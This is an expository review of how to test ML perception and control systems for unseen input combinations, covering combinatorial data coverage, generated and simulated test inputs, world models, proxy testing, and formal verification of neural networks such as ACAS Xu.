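Three scenes could cover all eight pairs, because a distant person lying down on a foggy night contains five of them. But if the detector missed that person, the tester would not know which pair was responsible. Eight separate scenes make a failure easier to trace, and the tester can add the foggy-night scene as a ninth.

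The calculation is a set difference. If *D* is the set of pairs that can occur in service and *S* is the set of pairs in the training data, the missing share is

|*D* \ *S*| ÷ |*D*| = 8 ÷ 54 ≈ 15%

where *D* \ *S* means the pairs in *D* that are not in *S*. Lanus, Kuhn and colleagues call this set-difference combinatorial coverage. A developer can also use it to compare two datasets, for instance to see which pairs occur in a new city but not in the city that supplied the training images.

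Coverage depends heavily on how many factors the developer combines. This dataset covers 100% of single values and 85% of pairs. Any scene that contains a missing pair is also missing from the training data. With these eight pairs missing, the data can include at most 71 of the 108 combinations of three values (66%) and at most 38 of the 81 full scenes (47%).

A missing pair is a good reason to run a test, but it doesn't show that the detector will fail. The detector may well recognise a person on a foggy night from what it learned on clear nights and foggy days. Conversely, a pair counts as present even if only one image in a million contains it, which may not be enough to learn from. Reporting the number of images for each pair is therefore more useful than marking the pair as present or absent.

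Someone also has to label the data. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to label recorded drives with less human work. People label a small set of clips using a list of 95 types of traffic conflict from a large American study of human drivers. A vision-language model learns from these labels and labels many more clips. A small model then learns to reproduce the labels from data that the car's software has already computed. This makes it practical to check large numbers of drives, but the small model can repeat the larger model's mistakes, and mislabelled clips could hide a gap in coverage.

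### Complete data and representative data

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects developers of learned systems to show that their data are both complete and representative. According to Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, data are complete if they span the combinations of operating conditions, and representative if they follow the distribution prescribed for those conditions. For completeness, EASA's guidance anticipates a check of pairs of conditions.

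A dataset can contain every value and still be unrepresentative. Suppose 90% of the detector's images show daylight, 8% dusk and 2% night, while the intended shares are 50%, 10% and 40%. Stefani and colleagues measure such a mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

*D*<sub>KL</sub> = Σ *P*(*x*) ln(*P*(*x*) ÷ *Q*(*x*))

where *P* is the intended distribution and *Q* the distribution in the data. Here the three terms are −0.29, 0.02 and 1.20, which add up to 0.93. On the scale that Stefani and colleagues propose, anything below 0.05 is excellent and 0.5 or more is a failure. EASA itself sets no thresholds.

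They applied this to 1.97 million rows of simulation data for two experimental neural networks that help aircraft avoid collisions, one by climbing or descending and the other by turning. They divided the range of most variables into 100 bins. To pass, a variable needed at least one sample in every bin and a distribution close enough to the intended one. Four of the eight variables passed. The difference in altitude between the two aircraft failed, although its data filled about 90% of the bins. Most of the data lay within 500 feet of zero, while the intended distribution was spread across 2,800 feet in each direction. The divergence between the two distributions was 1.04.

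However, Stefani and colleagues had to assume the intended distribution. They acknowledge that real encounters cluster at small altitude differences, so the failing grades may partly reflect that assumption rather than the data. The simulations also came from earlier work that was not designed to achieve coverage. The grades therefore illustrate the method rather than evaluate the two networks.

Stefani and colleagues' second measure is Cramér's *V*, which they define as √(χ² ÷ *n*), where *n* is the number of samples and χ² grows with the gap between the observed and expected counts. Altitude scored 0.17, which they rate as "good". But the published values don't seem to fit this formula. For the time remaining until the aircraft are closest, *V* is 0.0013, which implies a χ² of about 3 at most. With 100 bins, that would be an almost perfect match, yet they report that the χ² test firmly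 rejected this variable. The values would make more sense if the calculation had also divided χ² by the number of bins minus one. Without that extra division, altitude would score about 1.7, a clear failure on their scale.

Stefani and colleagues check each variable separately and leave combinations to a companion paper. A dataset could therefore pass all their checks and still lack a combination such as fog at night.

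### Giving every combination a probability

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, proposes a model of how often whole combinations of conditions occur. Engineers list the conditions, estimate how common each value is and describe how the conditions depend on one another, as temperature depends on the season. Software then calculates the probability of each combination, and testers draw their test cases according to those probabilities.

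Measured accuracy depends on the mix of test cases. Wiesbrock gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. It scores 94% if nine in ten test images show cats, and 86% if nine in ten show dogs. Combinatorial testing selects roughly equal numbers of each kind of input, so Wiesbrock considers its results invalid unless testers also know how common each kind is.

This is a fair criticism of combinatorial tests as a way to estimate accuracy, but testers mainly use them to find failures. Representative samples are good for measuring how often a system fails, but they often leave out the rare case a tester wants to check. If one street scene in 100,000 shows a distant person lying down on a foggy night, a representative sample of 10,000 scenes has only about a 10% chance of including one, whereas testers can deliberately include one in a combinatorial test set.

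Wiesbrock suggests combining the two approaches by assigning existing tests to the classes in the model and weighting their results by the probability of each class, though this changes how much statistical confidence the results support. The method can't produce a result for a class that has no tests.

An overall rate can also hide a high failure rate in one group. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a train's obstacle detector must miss no more than one person in 100 million. It misses one in 10 billion people with light skin and two in 100 million with dark skin. If the groups are equally common, the overall rate is about one in 100 million, even though the rate for people with dark skin is twice the limit. The developer therefore has to check each group separately, which is possible only if skin colour is on the list.

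Wiesbrock's model assumes that the list covers the operating conditions completely. The list should also be detailed enough that the system fails about equally often throughout each class, which Wiesbrock concedes is hardly possible to ensure with realistic resources. A rough model is still useful for estimating average performance, but it is least reliable for rare combinations, where engineers have the fewest observations.

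### Choosing tests by risk

Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*, selected tests by danger as well as frequency. A language model suggested hazardous conditions for a pedestrian detector, and manual review narrowed these to six: night, people close to vehicles, small or distant people, motion blur, glare and crowds. Each condition's weight reflects how serious a missed pedestrian would be, how common the condition is, how hard detection is and how much people might over-trust the system. Hüger added up the weights for each of 1,000 street images and selected the 200 with the highest totals.

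According to the abstract, this raised "critical failure discovery" from 34.0% under random sampling to 98.5%. These percentages are shares of the selected images, not of all failures. An image counts if it falls under at least one of the six listed conditions and the detector missed at least one pedestrian in it. This was true of 197 of the 200 high-risk images and 68 of the 200 random ones.

Most of this gap follows from the definition. None of the six conditions applied to 634 of the 1,000 images, so these had a risk score of zero and could not count, however many pedestrians the detector missed. Random selection could therefore reach only about 37% on average, and it reached 34.0%. The detector missed 95.5% of the pedestrians in the random sample, so failures were easy to find wherever there were people. The comparison shows that the method selects images from the listed conditions, as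 intended, but not that it finds more failures overall.

Another gap arises because Hüger used the detector's own output to label crowds, distant people and people close to vehicles. If the detector found nobody in an image, none of these labels could apply, and the image scored zero unless it was dark, blurred or full of glare. The method could therefore give the lowest priority to a clear daytime image in which the detector missed everyone.

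Hüger reports that only two of the 1,000 images showed night and three showed glare. The high-risk selection included both of the night images but none of the glare images. Hüger's protocol requires testers to report such shortages alongside the results. This may be its most useful feature, because a reader who knows that only two images showed night will not mistake the overall result for evidence about night driving.

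### Gaps on the list and gaps in the list

Counting conditions is most valuable before deployment. The developer of the pedestrian detector can learn that the training data contain no foggy nights without running the detector or waiting for an accident. They can then collect such images and test the detector on them, or keep the cars off the road on foggy nights. Neuron coverage would not reveal this gap. Counting conditions is probably the most practical method for finding unseen combinations of known factors.

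Even a thorough list of road conditions may leave out how the car's components interact. Shin (2026), in *Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, describes a vision component that mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow because of glare, and a planning component whose rules allow the car to drive through shadows. A team could mark "glare" and "pedestrian" as covered without testing how the planner responds to this mistake. Shin also notes that developers of driving systems still have no objective criterion for when they can safely stop generating tests.

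Full coverage also doesn't measure factors that nobody listed, such as the mascot's costume. Suppose the developer fills the eight gaps, so that the training data contain all 54 pairs, and then adds clothing to the list, with three values: ordinary, costume, and carrying something large. There are now 90 pairs. If everyone in the training data counts as "ordinary", the data contain 66 of them, and coverage falls from 100% to 73% even though the images are the same.

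## Can generated or simulated inputs supply what the training data lacks?

If the training data contain no foggy nights, a developer can generate or simulate images of them more quickly than camera cars can collect them. Sometimes this is also the only safe way to get the images, as when the scene is a person lying on a dark road in front of a moving car. A generative model learns to produce new pictures from examples, while a conventional simulator computes pictures from a description of the scene. Either kind of picture is useful as a test only if it is a valid input, meaning that it belongs to the system's task and keeps its intended label.

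### From a list of numbers to a picture

A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two neural networks trained together. The encoder compresses each training image into a short list of numbers, its latent code, and the decoder rebuilds the image from the code. Training reduces the difference between the original and rebuilt images and pushes the codes towards a standard normal distribution, in which each number averages 0 and rarely falls outside the range -3 to 3. A tester can then draw a random code from that distribution and use the decoder to turn it into a new image.

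For handwritten zeros, one number in the code might control the slant and another the stroke thickness. The code (0, 0) would then give an ordinary zero and (2.5, 2.5) a very slanted, thick one, even if no training image had both features. Most codes contain more numbers, and changing one often alters several features.

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) and diffusion models also turn random numbers into images. A GAN's generator learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it step by step.

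### Covering the improbable codes

Besides using generators to find decision boundaries, testers can use them to look for rare inputs. Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024), in *CIT4DNN*, do this by applying combinatorial testing to latent codes:

1. Train a VAE on the same data as the system under test. For the MNIST digits, the code has nine numbers.
2. Define rarity by the distance of a code from the centre, √(*z*<sub>1</sub>² + … + *z*<sub>*k*</sub>²). With nine numbers, a random code is typically about 3 from the centre. The tester chooses a band of distances that random codes seldom reach.
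3. Divide the range of each number into 20 intervals that random codes hit equally often.
4. Choose tests so that, for any three numbers in the code, every combination of intervals that is possible within the band occurs at least once. Three numbers have up to 20³ = 8,000 such combinations.
5. Pick a code for each test. If it falls outside the band, a solver finds one inside the band that keeps to the same intervals.
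6. Decode the codes into images and run two models trained on the same data. A disagreement counts as a fault. For steering and runway guidance, the two outputs must have opposite signs and differ by more than 5% of the output range.

The table compares an ordinary region, which holds 99% of random codes, with a rare one that holds about one in 10,000.

| Dataset | Tests, ordinary | Disagreements, ordinary | Tests, rare | Disagreements, rare |
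| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (digits) | 14,658 | 5.2% | 16,073 | 19.6% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 17,777 | 24.4% | 18,366 | 27.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 29,702 | 18.6% | 29,717 | 24.6% |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 13,504 | 12.9% | 15,446 | 17.0% |
| Udacity (simulated driving) | 26,028 | 6.0% | 26,071 | 6.0% |

The method is more efficient than random sampling. For digits, it covered every possible three-way combination in the rare region in 74 seconds. In an hour, random sampling drew 1.5 billion codes, but only about 158,000 fell in the region, and these covered 88% of the combinations.

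The fault counts are harder to interpret. The two digit models were 99.05% and 98.53% accurate on real test images, so they can have disagreed on at most about 2.4% of those. But they disagreed on 5.2% of the generated digits, even in the ordinary region. This is partly because the tests include unusual combinations by design, but some of the images may also have been too unclear to have a correct label. Dola and colleagues checked realism by looking at samples and with statistical measures, but they applied the measures only to the ordinary region. The extra disagreements in the rare region could therefore come from difficult digits or from bad images. Dola and colleagues expect that codes too far from the centre will stop producing anything that resembles the training data.

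### Is a rare code a rare event?

A code's distance from the centre shows at best how unusual an image is compared with the training data. The earlier dataset had 2% night images instead of the intended 40%, so night scenes could have outlying codes even though the cars encounter them every evening. To find out how rare an input is in use, the tester needs the operational profile, which is the probabilities of different inputs in service. Dola and colleagues did not compare their rare regions with such a profile.

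Distance can also mislead because few random codes fall very close to the centre, where probability density is highest but the zone is tiny. The published procedure therefore counts two zones as rare, which for digits are distances of about 0.44 to 0.75 and about 6.0 to 6.8. Tests from the inner zone may show nothing unusual, since Merabishvili and colleagues found, using a different type of generator, that moving codes towards the average made the images less varied.

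A VAE may also leave out details the tester cares about. A distant pedestrian takes up few pixels and contributes little to the difference between the original and rebuilt images, so the latent code may barely record whether the person is there.

### Do people recognise the images?

In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) asked 220 people to label images from five generators. Every image had caused a misclassification. The digits and house numbers all started as a 5, and the photographs as a pizza. Two people labelled each image, and the study left out any image whose validity they disagreed on. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of images that were valid, and the second is the percentage of valid images that still showed the starting class.

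| Generator | What it changes | Digits | House numbers | Photographs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepXplore | pixels | 81 / 92 | 77 / 79 | 90 / 94 |
| DLFuzz | pixels | 100 / 99 | 96 / 50 | 100 / 95 |
| Sinvad | latent code | 100 / 58 | 90 / 9 | 60 / 83 |
| Feature Perturbations | values inside the generator | 99 / 54 | 81 / 46 | 100 / 100 |
| DeepJanus | points on drawn curves | 100 / 93 | 61 / 9 | not applicable |

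Sinvad's house numbers show why testers have to check both that a generated image is recognisable and that it keeps its original label. People recognised a number in 90% of the images, but only 9% of those still showed a 5, so about 8% were usable tests. For the rest, the classifier may have been right not to output a 5. The photograph results are less certain because each generator made only 20 images, and people agreed on just ten of Sinvad's.

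The approaches failed for different reasons. DeepXplore sometimes changed so many pixels that the picture became almost white or black. Unlike Feature Perturbations, Sinvad didn't keep its generator's internal values within the range seen in training, which probably explains its poor results on house numbers and photographs. DeepJanus drew house numbers as black-and-white outlines that looked quite unlike the originals.

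Riccio and Tonella also tried two automatic checks, which accept an image if a VAE trained on the system's training data can rebuild it well. The checks agreed with people 78% of the time. But they accepted every photograph, including four of Sinvad's that people rejected, and they rejected almost all of DeepJanus's house numbers, although people agreed on 76 of these and recognised 46 of them. Checks based on resemblance to the training data can therefore discard valid but unfamiliar inputs, which are the most useful to a tester looking for gaps.

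### Do newer generators do better?

*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) used the same search method with a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model, starting with 100 codes per task. The study recruited 364 people to judge the results. For the larger of two step sizes, the table counts the images that fooled the classifier but that people still recognised as the starting class.

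| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (digits) | 36 | 42 | 12 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8 | 15 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 4 | 5 | 37 |
| ImageNet, teddy bears | 9 | 23 | 46 |
| ImageNet, pizzas | 15 | 44 | 63 |

The diffusion model was much better on photographs and worse on digits and house numbers. It was a version of Stable Diffusion, which had learned from a vast collection of other pictures before being adapted to each task, while the VAEs had only the classifier's own training data. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of a better design from that of broader data. Simple VAEs do seem too limited for detailed photographs. In *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators*, Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2025) tried to adapt Sinvad's VAE to ImageNet and could not get it to work.

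*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* presents another diffusion-based tool. People judged that 79% of its ImageNet images kept their label, compared with 46% for Maryam and colleagues' diffusion method and 29% for Mimicry, the boundary-search tool described earlier. The ratings of Maryam and colleagues' method cover only teddy bears and pizzas. The HyperNet tool attaches an extra network to the diffusion model and adjusts it separately for each image until the classifier fails. On ImageNet this took about 17 to 25 runs of the classifier on average, compared with about 2,500 for Mimicry.

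A high error rate alone is weak evidence that a generator is good. *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, 2025) reports error rates of up to about 62% on images made by mixing part of another class's latent code into an image's own. But blending classes can also change the correct label, so the rate is meaningful only if people confirm the labels.

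*Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) reduces this problem by changing one feature at a time. If a classifier is supposed to detect glasses, changing a person's eyebrows should not affect its answer, so a large change in its score indicates a fault. A vision-language model decides which features are relevant, and its mistakes can produce false alarms or hide faults. The method can reveal that a classifier depends on a feature nobody thought to test, but only if the generator already varies that feature.

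*Generating Latent Space Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks* reports that, for traffic signs and digits, searching a latent space gave results up to 75 times better than sampling it at random. It recommends using such searches alongside tests designed by experts, which seems sensible because the search can try combinations that experts overlook and experts can add things that the data lack.

### Where can something new come from?

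A generator trained only on the system's own training data depends on those data, random numbers and its designers' choices. The random numbers contain no facts about streets. Information theory expresses this as the data processing inequality. If *W* is the real world, *D* the training data and *X* a generated image, and nothing else connects *X* to *W*, then

*I*(*W*; *X*) ≤ *I*(*W*; *D*)

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. The image can't reveal more about the world than the training data do. Designers can add some knowledge of their own, for example by building in the assumption that a pedestrian is still a pedestrian when moved to the left.

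Such images can still make good tests, because a model may fail on a new combination of familiar features. A generator trained on foggy days and clear nights, for example, might produce a foggy night that exposes a failure. The disagreements that Dola and colleagues found support this idea, subject to the doubts about validity. But the generator still can't supply a mascot that is missing from its training data.

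What the training data lacks can come from broader data, the laws of physics or a person's imagination. If a generative model was trained on web videos that include mascots at football matches, it may be able to place one on a road. A simulator can calculate from the physics of light how headlights illuminate a wet street that nobody has filmed. A person can also think of a rare case, such as a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume, and request it.

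### What simulators add

In a simulator, the tester chooses the road, the weather and the behaviour of everyone in the scene. The simulator places the pedestrian, so it can also supply the correct label, which solves the labelling problem that generated photographs have. The tester can repeat a near-collision a thousand times and change only the car's speed. In a closed-loop simulation, the driving software's actions affect what happens next. If it brakes late, the next images show the pedestrian closer, so the tester can see whether a brief failure to detect someone leads to a crash, which separate images can't show.

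Results from a physics-based simulator may not hold on real roads, or even in another simulator. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2021), Borg and colleagues tested a pedestrian-detection system in two commercial simulators. An automated search found dangerous scenarios in both, but the safety violations and the movements of cars and pedestrians differed notably when the same scenarios ran in each simulator. The researchers recommended using more than one simulator.

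In *Mind the Gap!* (2021), Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella tested a small self-driving car and its digital copy. Some results carried over to the physical car and others did not. Biagiola and colleagues followed Borg's advice in *Two is Better Than One* (2023), counting a failure only if it occurred in both of two general-purpose simulators. This predicted failures in a more faithful simulation of a small car better than either simulator did alone. Agreement between simulators is therefore useful evidence, but both may omit the same thing, such as how a reflective costume scatters light.

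Conventional simulators also contain only what someone has modelled. Newer ones look more realistic because they rebuild scenes from recorded drives, but NVIDIA (2026) describes them as limited by the data originally captured and poor at handling new scenes. For example, if the recording car drove straight on at a junction, its cameras may never have captured the view down the street to the right. NVIDIA's OmniDreams simulator generates the missing view, which the company presents as a way to explore situations that nobody has recorded. The generated street may look right but differ from the real one, because the model has no recording of that view to work from.

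### Events that the fleet never recorded

A world model is a generative model that predicts how a scene will change in response to actions. Waymo (2026) announced one in February, when its driverless cars had travelled nearly 200 million miles. It is based on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose world model, which was trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo says this broad training lets the model simulate situations its cars have never encountered. Its examples include a tornado, an elephant, a flooded street with floating furniture, and a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus rex.

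Engineers can describe a scene in words, rearrange the road and its users, or change how the car drives. The model produces both camera images and lidar data, which measure distances with laser pulses. Ordinary videos contain no lidar data, so Waymo trained the model further to convert what it had learned from video into the readings of Waymo's sensors. The model can also turn dashcam or phone footage into a simulation of what a Waymo car would have sensed. Waymo considers this the most realistic option because the scene comes from a real recording.

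These examples are good evidence that broader data let a generator produce things that a company's own recordings lack. A list of factors such as light, weather, posture and distance would miss something like the dinosaur costume. But Waymo's announcement contains only demonstrations, with no measurements of accuracy. It doesn't show whether the driving software reacts to a generated elephant as it would to a real one. If the fleet has never encountered an elephant, there may be no real lidar recording to compare with the generated one.

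Waymo or another developer could check this indirectly. They could train the world model without any recordings of one rare event, such as a car driving the wrong way, then use it to generate similar events and compare how the driving software responds to the real and generated versions. If the responses matched closely for several kinds of event, results on elephants would be more believable, though this would not prove them correct.

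Someone also had to think of the elephant and the dinosaur. A language model can suggest scenes, as in Hüger's study of pedestrian detection, but its suggestions depend on its own training data. World models make it much easier to test an idea once someone has it, but they don't show that the list of ideas is complete.

### Testing a similar system instead

Some tests are too dangerous, too expensive or practically impossible to arrange. For these cases, Laplante, DeFranco and colleagues (2024), in *Proxy Validation and Verification for Critical AI Systems*, a white paper from NIST, propose testing a similar but less critical system, or reusing results from one. They suggest five phases:

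1. Assess how much harm a failure of the critical system could do.
2. Look for similar systems, or build one, by comparing environment, purpose, operation, algorithms and development methods.
3. Run the same scenarios on the substitutes and the critical system to check that they behave alike.
4. List ways in which each substitute could fail or be misused, and rank them by risk.
5. Test those cases on the substitutes.

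In one example, a robot vacuum, a robot weed killer and a robot lawn mower serve as increasingly demanding substitutes for an autonomous vehicle. All are assumed to use similar methods of navigation and obstacle avoidance. A team could disable the weed killer's camera and watch what it does without endangering traffic.

The white paper reports no experiment showing that such results carry over, and its worked example gives little reason to trust the comparison. The example rates the vacuum and the vehicle the same on everything except social consequences, and gives both the highest possible score for risk to people. Laplante and colleagues acknowledge that a substitute is unlikely to cover the critical system completely, and that confidence in the results depends on equivalent training data, which may be impossible to obtain.

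The idea is reasonable for rules that the robot vacuum and the car share, such as stopping when a sensor fails, but much weaker for learned behaviour. D'Amour and colleagues found that models trained on the same data could respond differently to stress when only their random seeds differed, and the vacuum and the car don't share training data. If the vacuum avoids a person in a mascot costume in a living room, that is very little evidence that the car will detect one outside a stadium.

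## Can a proof cover inputs that no test tries?

Each test tries one input, so a system that passes a million tests may still fail the next. Formal verification proves mathematically that a property holds for every input in a region. The proof is calculated from the network's finished weights, not its training data, so it also covers inputs in the region that never occurred in training, including unseen combinations. *DeepSafe* (2017) gives the finite size of training and test sets as a reason to verify networks in safety-critical systems.

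The engineer has to supply the trained network, the region and the property. The verification tool then returns a proof, a counterexample (an input in the region that breaks the property) or no answer.

### A small proof

Take a network with two inputs, *a* and *b*, each between 0 and 1, and the output

*y* = max(0, *a* − *b*) + max(0, *a* + *b* − 1)

Each "max" is a ReLU unit, which turns negative numbers into zero. Suppose the output must never exceed 1.5. Boundary tests at the four corners give 0, 0, 1 and 1, all below the limit, but they leave infinitely many points untried.

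Interval arithmetic works out the range of possible values at each step. Since *a* − *b* lies between −1 and 1, the first unit's output lies between 0 and 1. The second unit's output has the same range, so *y* is at most 2. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the property, and the true maximum is 1. The bound is loose because the calculation treats the two units as if each had its own *b*, when they share one *b* and the first unit can reach 1 only if it is 0 and the second only if it is 1.

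Splitting the range of *b* in half reduces this error:

| Range of *b* | First unit at most | Second unit at most | *y* at most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

The two halves cover the whole region, so *y* is never above 1.5. Splitting *b* into *n* equal parts gives a bound of 1 + 1/*n*. Ten parts would prove that *y* is at most 1.1, but no number of parts would prove that it is at most 1.

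### Exact solvers and bound propagation

An exact solver can prove that last property by splitting it into cases. Each ReLU unit is either active (its input is positive) or inactive, so two units give four cases. In each case *y* is a simple formula: 2*a* − 1, *a* − *b*, *a* + *b* − 1, or 0. None of these can exceed 1. However, *n* units give up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> cases, which for 300 units is about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>. Good solvers rule out most cases in large groups, but the problem is NP-complete, so some networks can still take impractically long.

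Bound propagation calculates outer limits layer by layer, as in the interval example. The best current tools carry formulas forward instead of plain ranges. When *z* is between −1 and 1, max(0, *z*) is never more than (*z* + 1)/2. Applying this to both units gives

*y* ≤ (*a* − *b* + 1)/2 + (*a* + *b*)/2 = *a* + 1/2

Here *b* cancels out, which proves the limit of 1.5 without splitting. When the bound is still too weak, the tool splits the region, or splits one unit into its active and inactive cases, and tries again. *Out of the Shadows* (2025) speeds this up by repeatedly shrinking the region to the part that might still be unsafe.

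In a 2025 draft on analysing AI systems, ISO/IEC describes solvers as more precise but harder to apply to large networks. Methods that calculate outer limits, such as bound propagation, handle larger networks. Their proofs are correct, but they may fail to prove some properties that hold. With enough splitting, bound propagation can also settle many questions exactly, so the two families overlap.

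### The aircraft networks that started the field

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied an exact solver to a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's designers had replaced a two-gigabyte table of advice with 45 small neural networks. Each network has 300 ReLU units and takes five inputs: the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these couldn't rule out wrong advice for inputs between the simulated ones.

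The team checked ten properties. Some applied to a single network and others to most or all of them, for a total of 171 checks. The solver proved the property in 130 checks, found counterexamples in 36 and ran out of time on five. For example, it proved that 42 networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead.

Of the 36 counterexamples, 35 concerned one property, that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. This behaviour was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice, so the property was wrong. The other counterexample was a real disagreement with the original table. Simulations had already shown it, and the developers planned to fix it by retraining. The solver's main contribution was therefore the 130 proofs, which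 simulations could not have provided, however many were run.

Even these proofs cover only the advice. Katz, Barrett and colleagues left it to later work to show that an aircraft following the advice would avoid a collision.

### How large a network can tools verify?

The calculations have become much faster. In 2017, proving one property for 41 networks took about 110 hours of computing. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools each settled all 186 ACAS Xu checks within the limit of 116 seconds per check.

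The competition compared 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which uses bound propagation with splitting, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 checks in the main track. The table shows its results on six sets of checks.

| Network | Adjustable parameters | Region in each check | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | ranges of five flight measurements | 139 | 47 | 0 |
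| VGGNet-16, photographs | 138 million | changes to between one pixel and the whole image | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers, small photographs | 68,000 to 76,000 | every pixel value changes by up to 1/255 of its range | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| MetaRoom, indoor objects | 466,000 to 7.4 million | tiny camera movements, such as 0.01 mm | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| safeNLP, sentences | 4,000 | a box around rewordings of one sentence | 418 | 662 | 0 |
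| cGAN, generated road images | 500,000 to 68 million | small ranges of five numbers that control the image | 8 | 12 | 1 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The tool proved every property of the largest network, but left more than a third of the checks unsettled on vision transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Transformers contain operations that are harder to bound. The benchmark's designers had already made these ones unusually shallow and narrow.

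Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, though this may reduce its accuracy. One network in the competition classified 57% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. For 35% of the images, a tool could prove that the network's answer would stay correct under any change of up to 8/255 to each pixel value. Both rates would be too low for a pedestrian detector.

The tools can also be wrong. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer checks, while the winner reported 123, but ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. The designers of the vision-transformer benchmark had removed most images with known counterexamples, so a false proof on it would be hard to notice. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one such answer. Vibecheck, which came second, gave none, although its developers had built it in two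 months, largely with Anthropic's Claude. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that other software can check, so that it matters less who or what wrote the tool.

### Why "pedestrian in snow" is hard to write down

An engineer can describe a range of inputs by its limits, such as closing speeds from 0 to 200 metres per second and distances from 5 to 10 kilometres. These four numbers define a region that contains every combination of speed and distance within those ranges, and the engineer knows roughly what advice is right throughout it. Verification is therefore a good method for extreme values and unseen combinations when a system has a few inputs with a physical meaning.

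A camera image also consists of numbers, but no single pixel represents snow. Suppose pixel brightness runs from 0 to 255, and a snowflake changes one pixel from 40 to 240. A flake can appear anywhere, so to include snow by setting a range for each pixel, the engineer would have to let every pixel change by that much. The resulting set of images would include some with no pedestrian, so even a perfect detector would fail the check. A narrower set requires another model that converts an amount of snow into pixels, and that model may be wrong.

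ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), the international standard numbered 24029-2, makes a similar distinction. For air-traffic systems, engineers can specify a global property by stating the valid values of each input. Where single inputs have no meaning, they more often check local robustness, which means that the answer stays the same for all small changes to one example. For a model *h*, an example *x* and a limit *δ*, the property is

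*h*(*x*′) = *h*(*x*) for every *x*′ that differs from *x* by at most *δ* in each value

A proof of this kind rules out small adversarial changes to one photograph, but it doesn't apply to the next photograph. Grese and Pasareanu, in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, recommend verifying larger regions. The tester groups data points that are close together and share a label, then looks for the largest distance from each group's centre within which the network provably gives the same answer. These regions still surround existing data, so a person in a mascot costume would probably fall outside them if the data contained no mascots.

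Defining the region that a proof covers is no easier for text. The safeNLP checks involve two networks, one of which recognises when a user asks a chatbot whether it is human. A language model converts each rewording of a sentence into numbers, and the region is the smallest box that contains all the results. The box may include points that match no real sentence and may exclude rewordings that nobody thought of. The proof does not cover the language model that produces the numbers.

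Factors that nobody listed remain a problem even for ACAS Xu. Its five inputs cover only one other aircraft, so a proof about the networks can't establish what advice is right when two aircraft approach at once. If a sensor reports the wrong distance, the proof applies to the reported distance rather than the actual one.

### Using a generator to define the region

Some researchers respond to the snow problem by using a generative model to define the region. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) explains that they substitute a generator for the camera because there is no established way to describe mathematically the range of real images a system might meet.

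Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, did this for a network that steers an aircraft along a runway using a wing camera. They took these steps:

1. They collected 10,000 images from a flight simulator and reduced them to 8 × 16 pixels.
2. They trained a generator to produce such an image from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two latent numbers for other variation, such as whether a painted dash is visible.
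3. They joined the generator to the steering network. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128, so ranges are easy to write.
4. They divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells, calculated the range of steering commands in each cell, and worked out which cells the aircraft could reach next.

The calculation showed that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it if its initial heading error is reasonably small. If it starts within 10 degrees of the right heading, it gets close to the centre line within 16 seconds. These guarantees hold only for images the generator can produce. All the training images came from one 200-metre stretch of one simulated runway, and the team left other weather and times of day to future work.

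The team measured how well the generator covered the training images by finding the closest image it could produce to each one. They found that an alternative version of the generator could produce almost no runway images with a centre-line dash. A proof based on that version would have been mathematically valid but would have left out much of the runway. The measure can't detect what the training images lack, such as snow.

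Competition tools now handle this kind of calculation easily, and nine of them settled all 60 checks in a set derived from the runway system. The generator is the weak point. In the competition's cGAN checks, a generator draws a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. In 12 of 21 checks, the tools found inputs for which the estimate fell outside the permitted range, and either network could be the cause.

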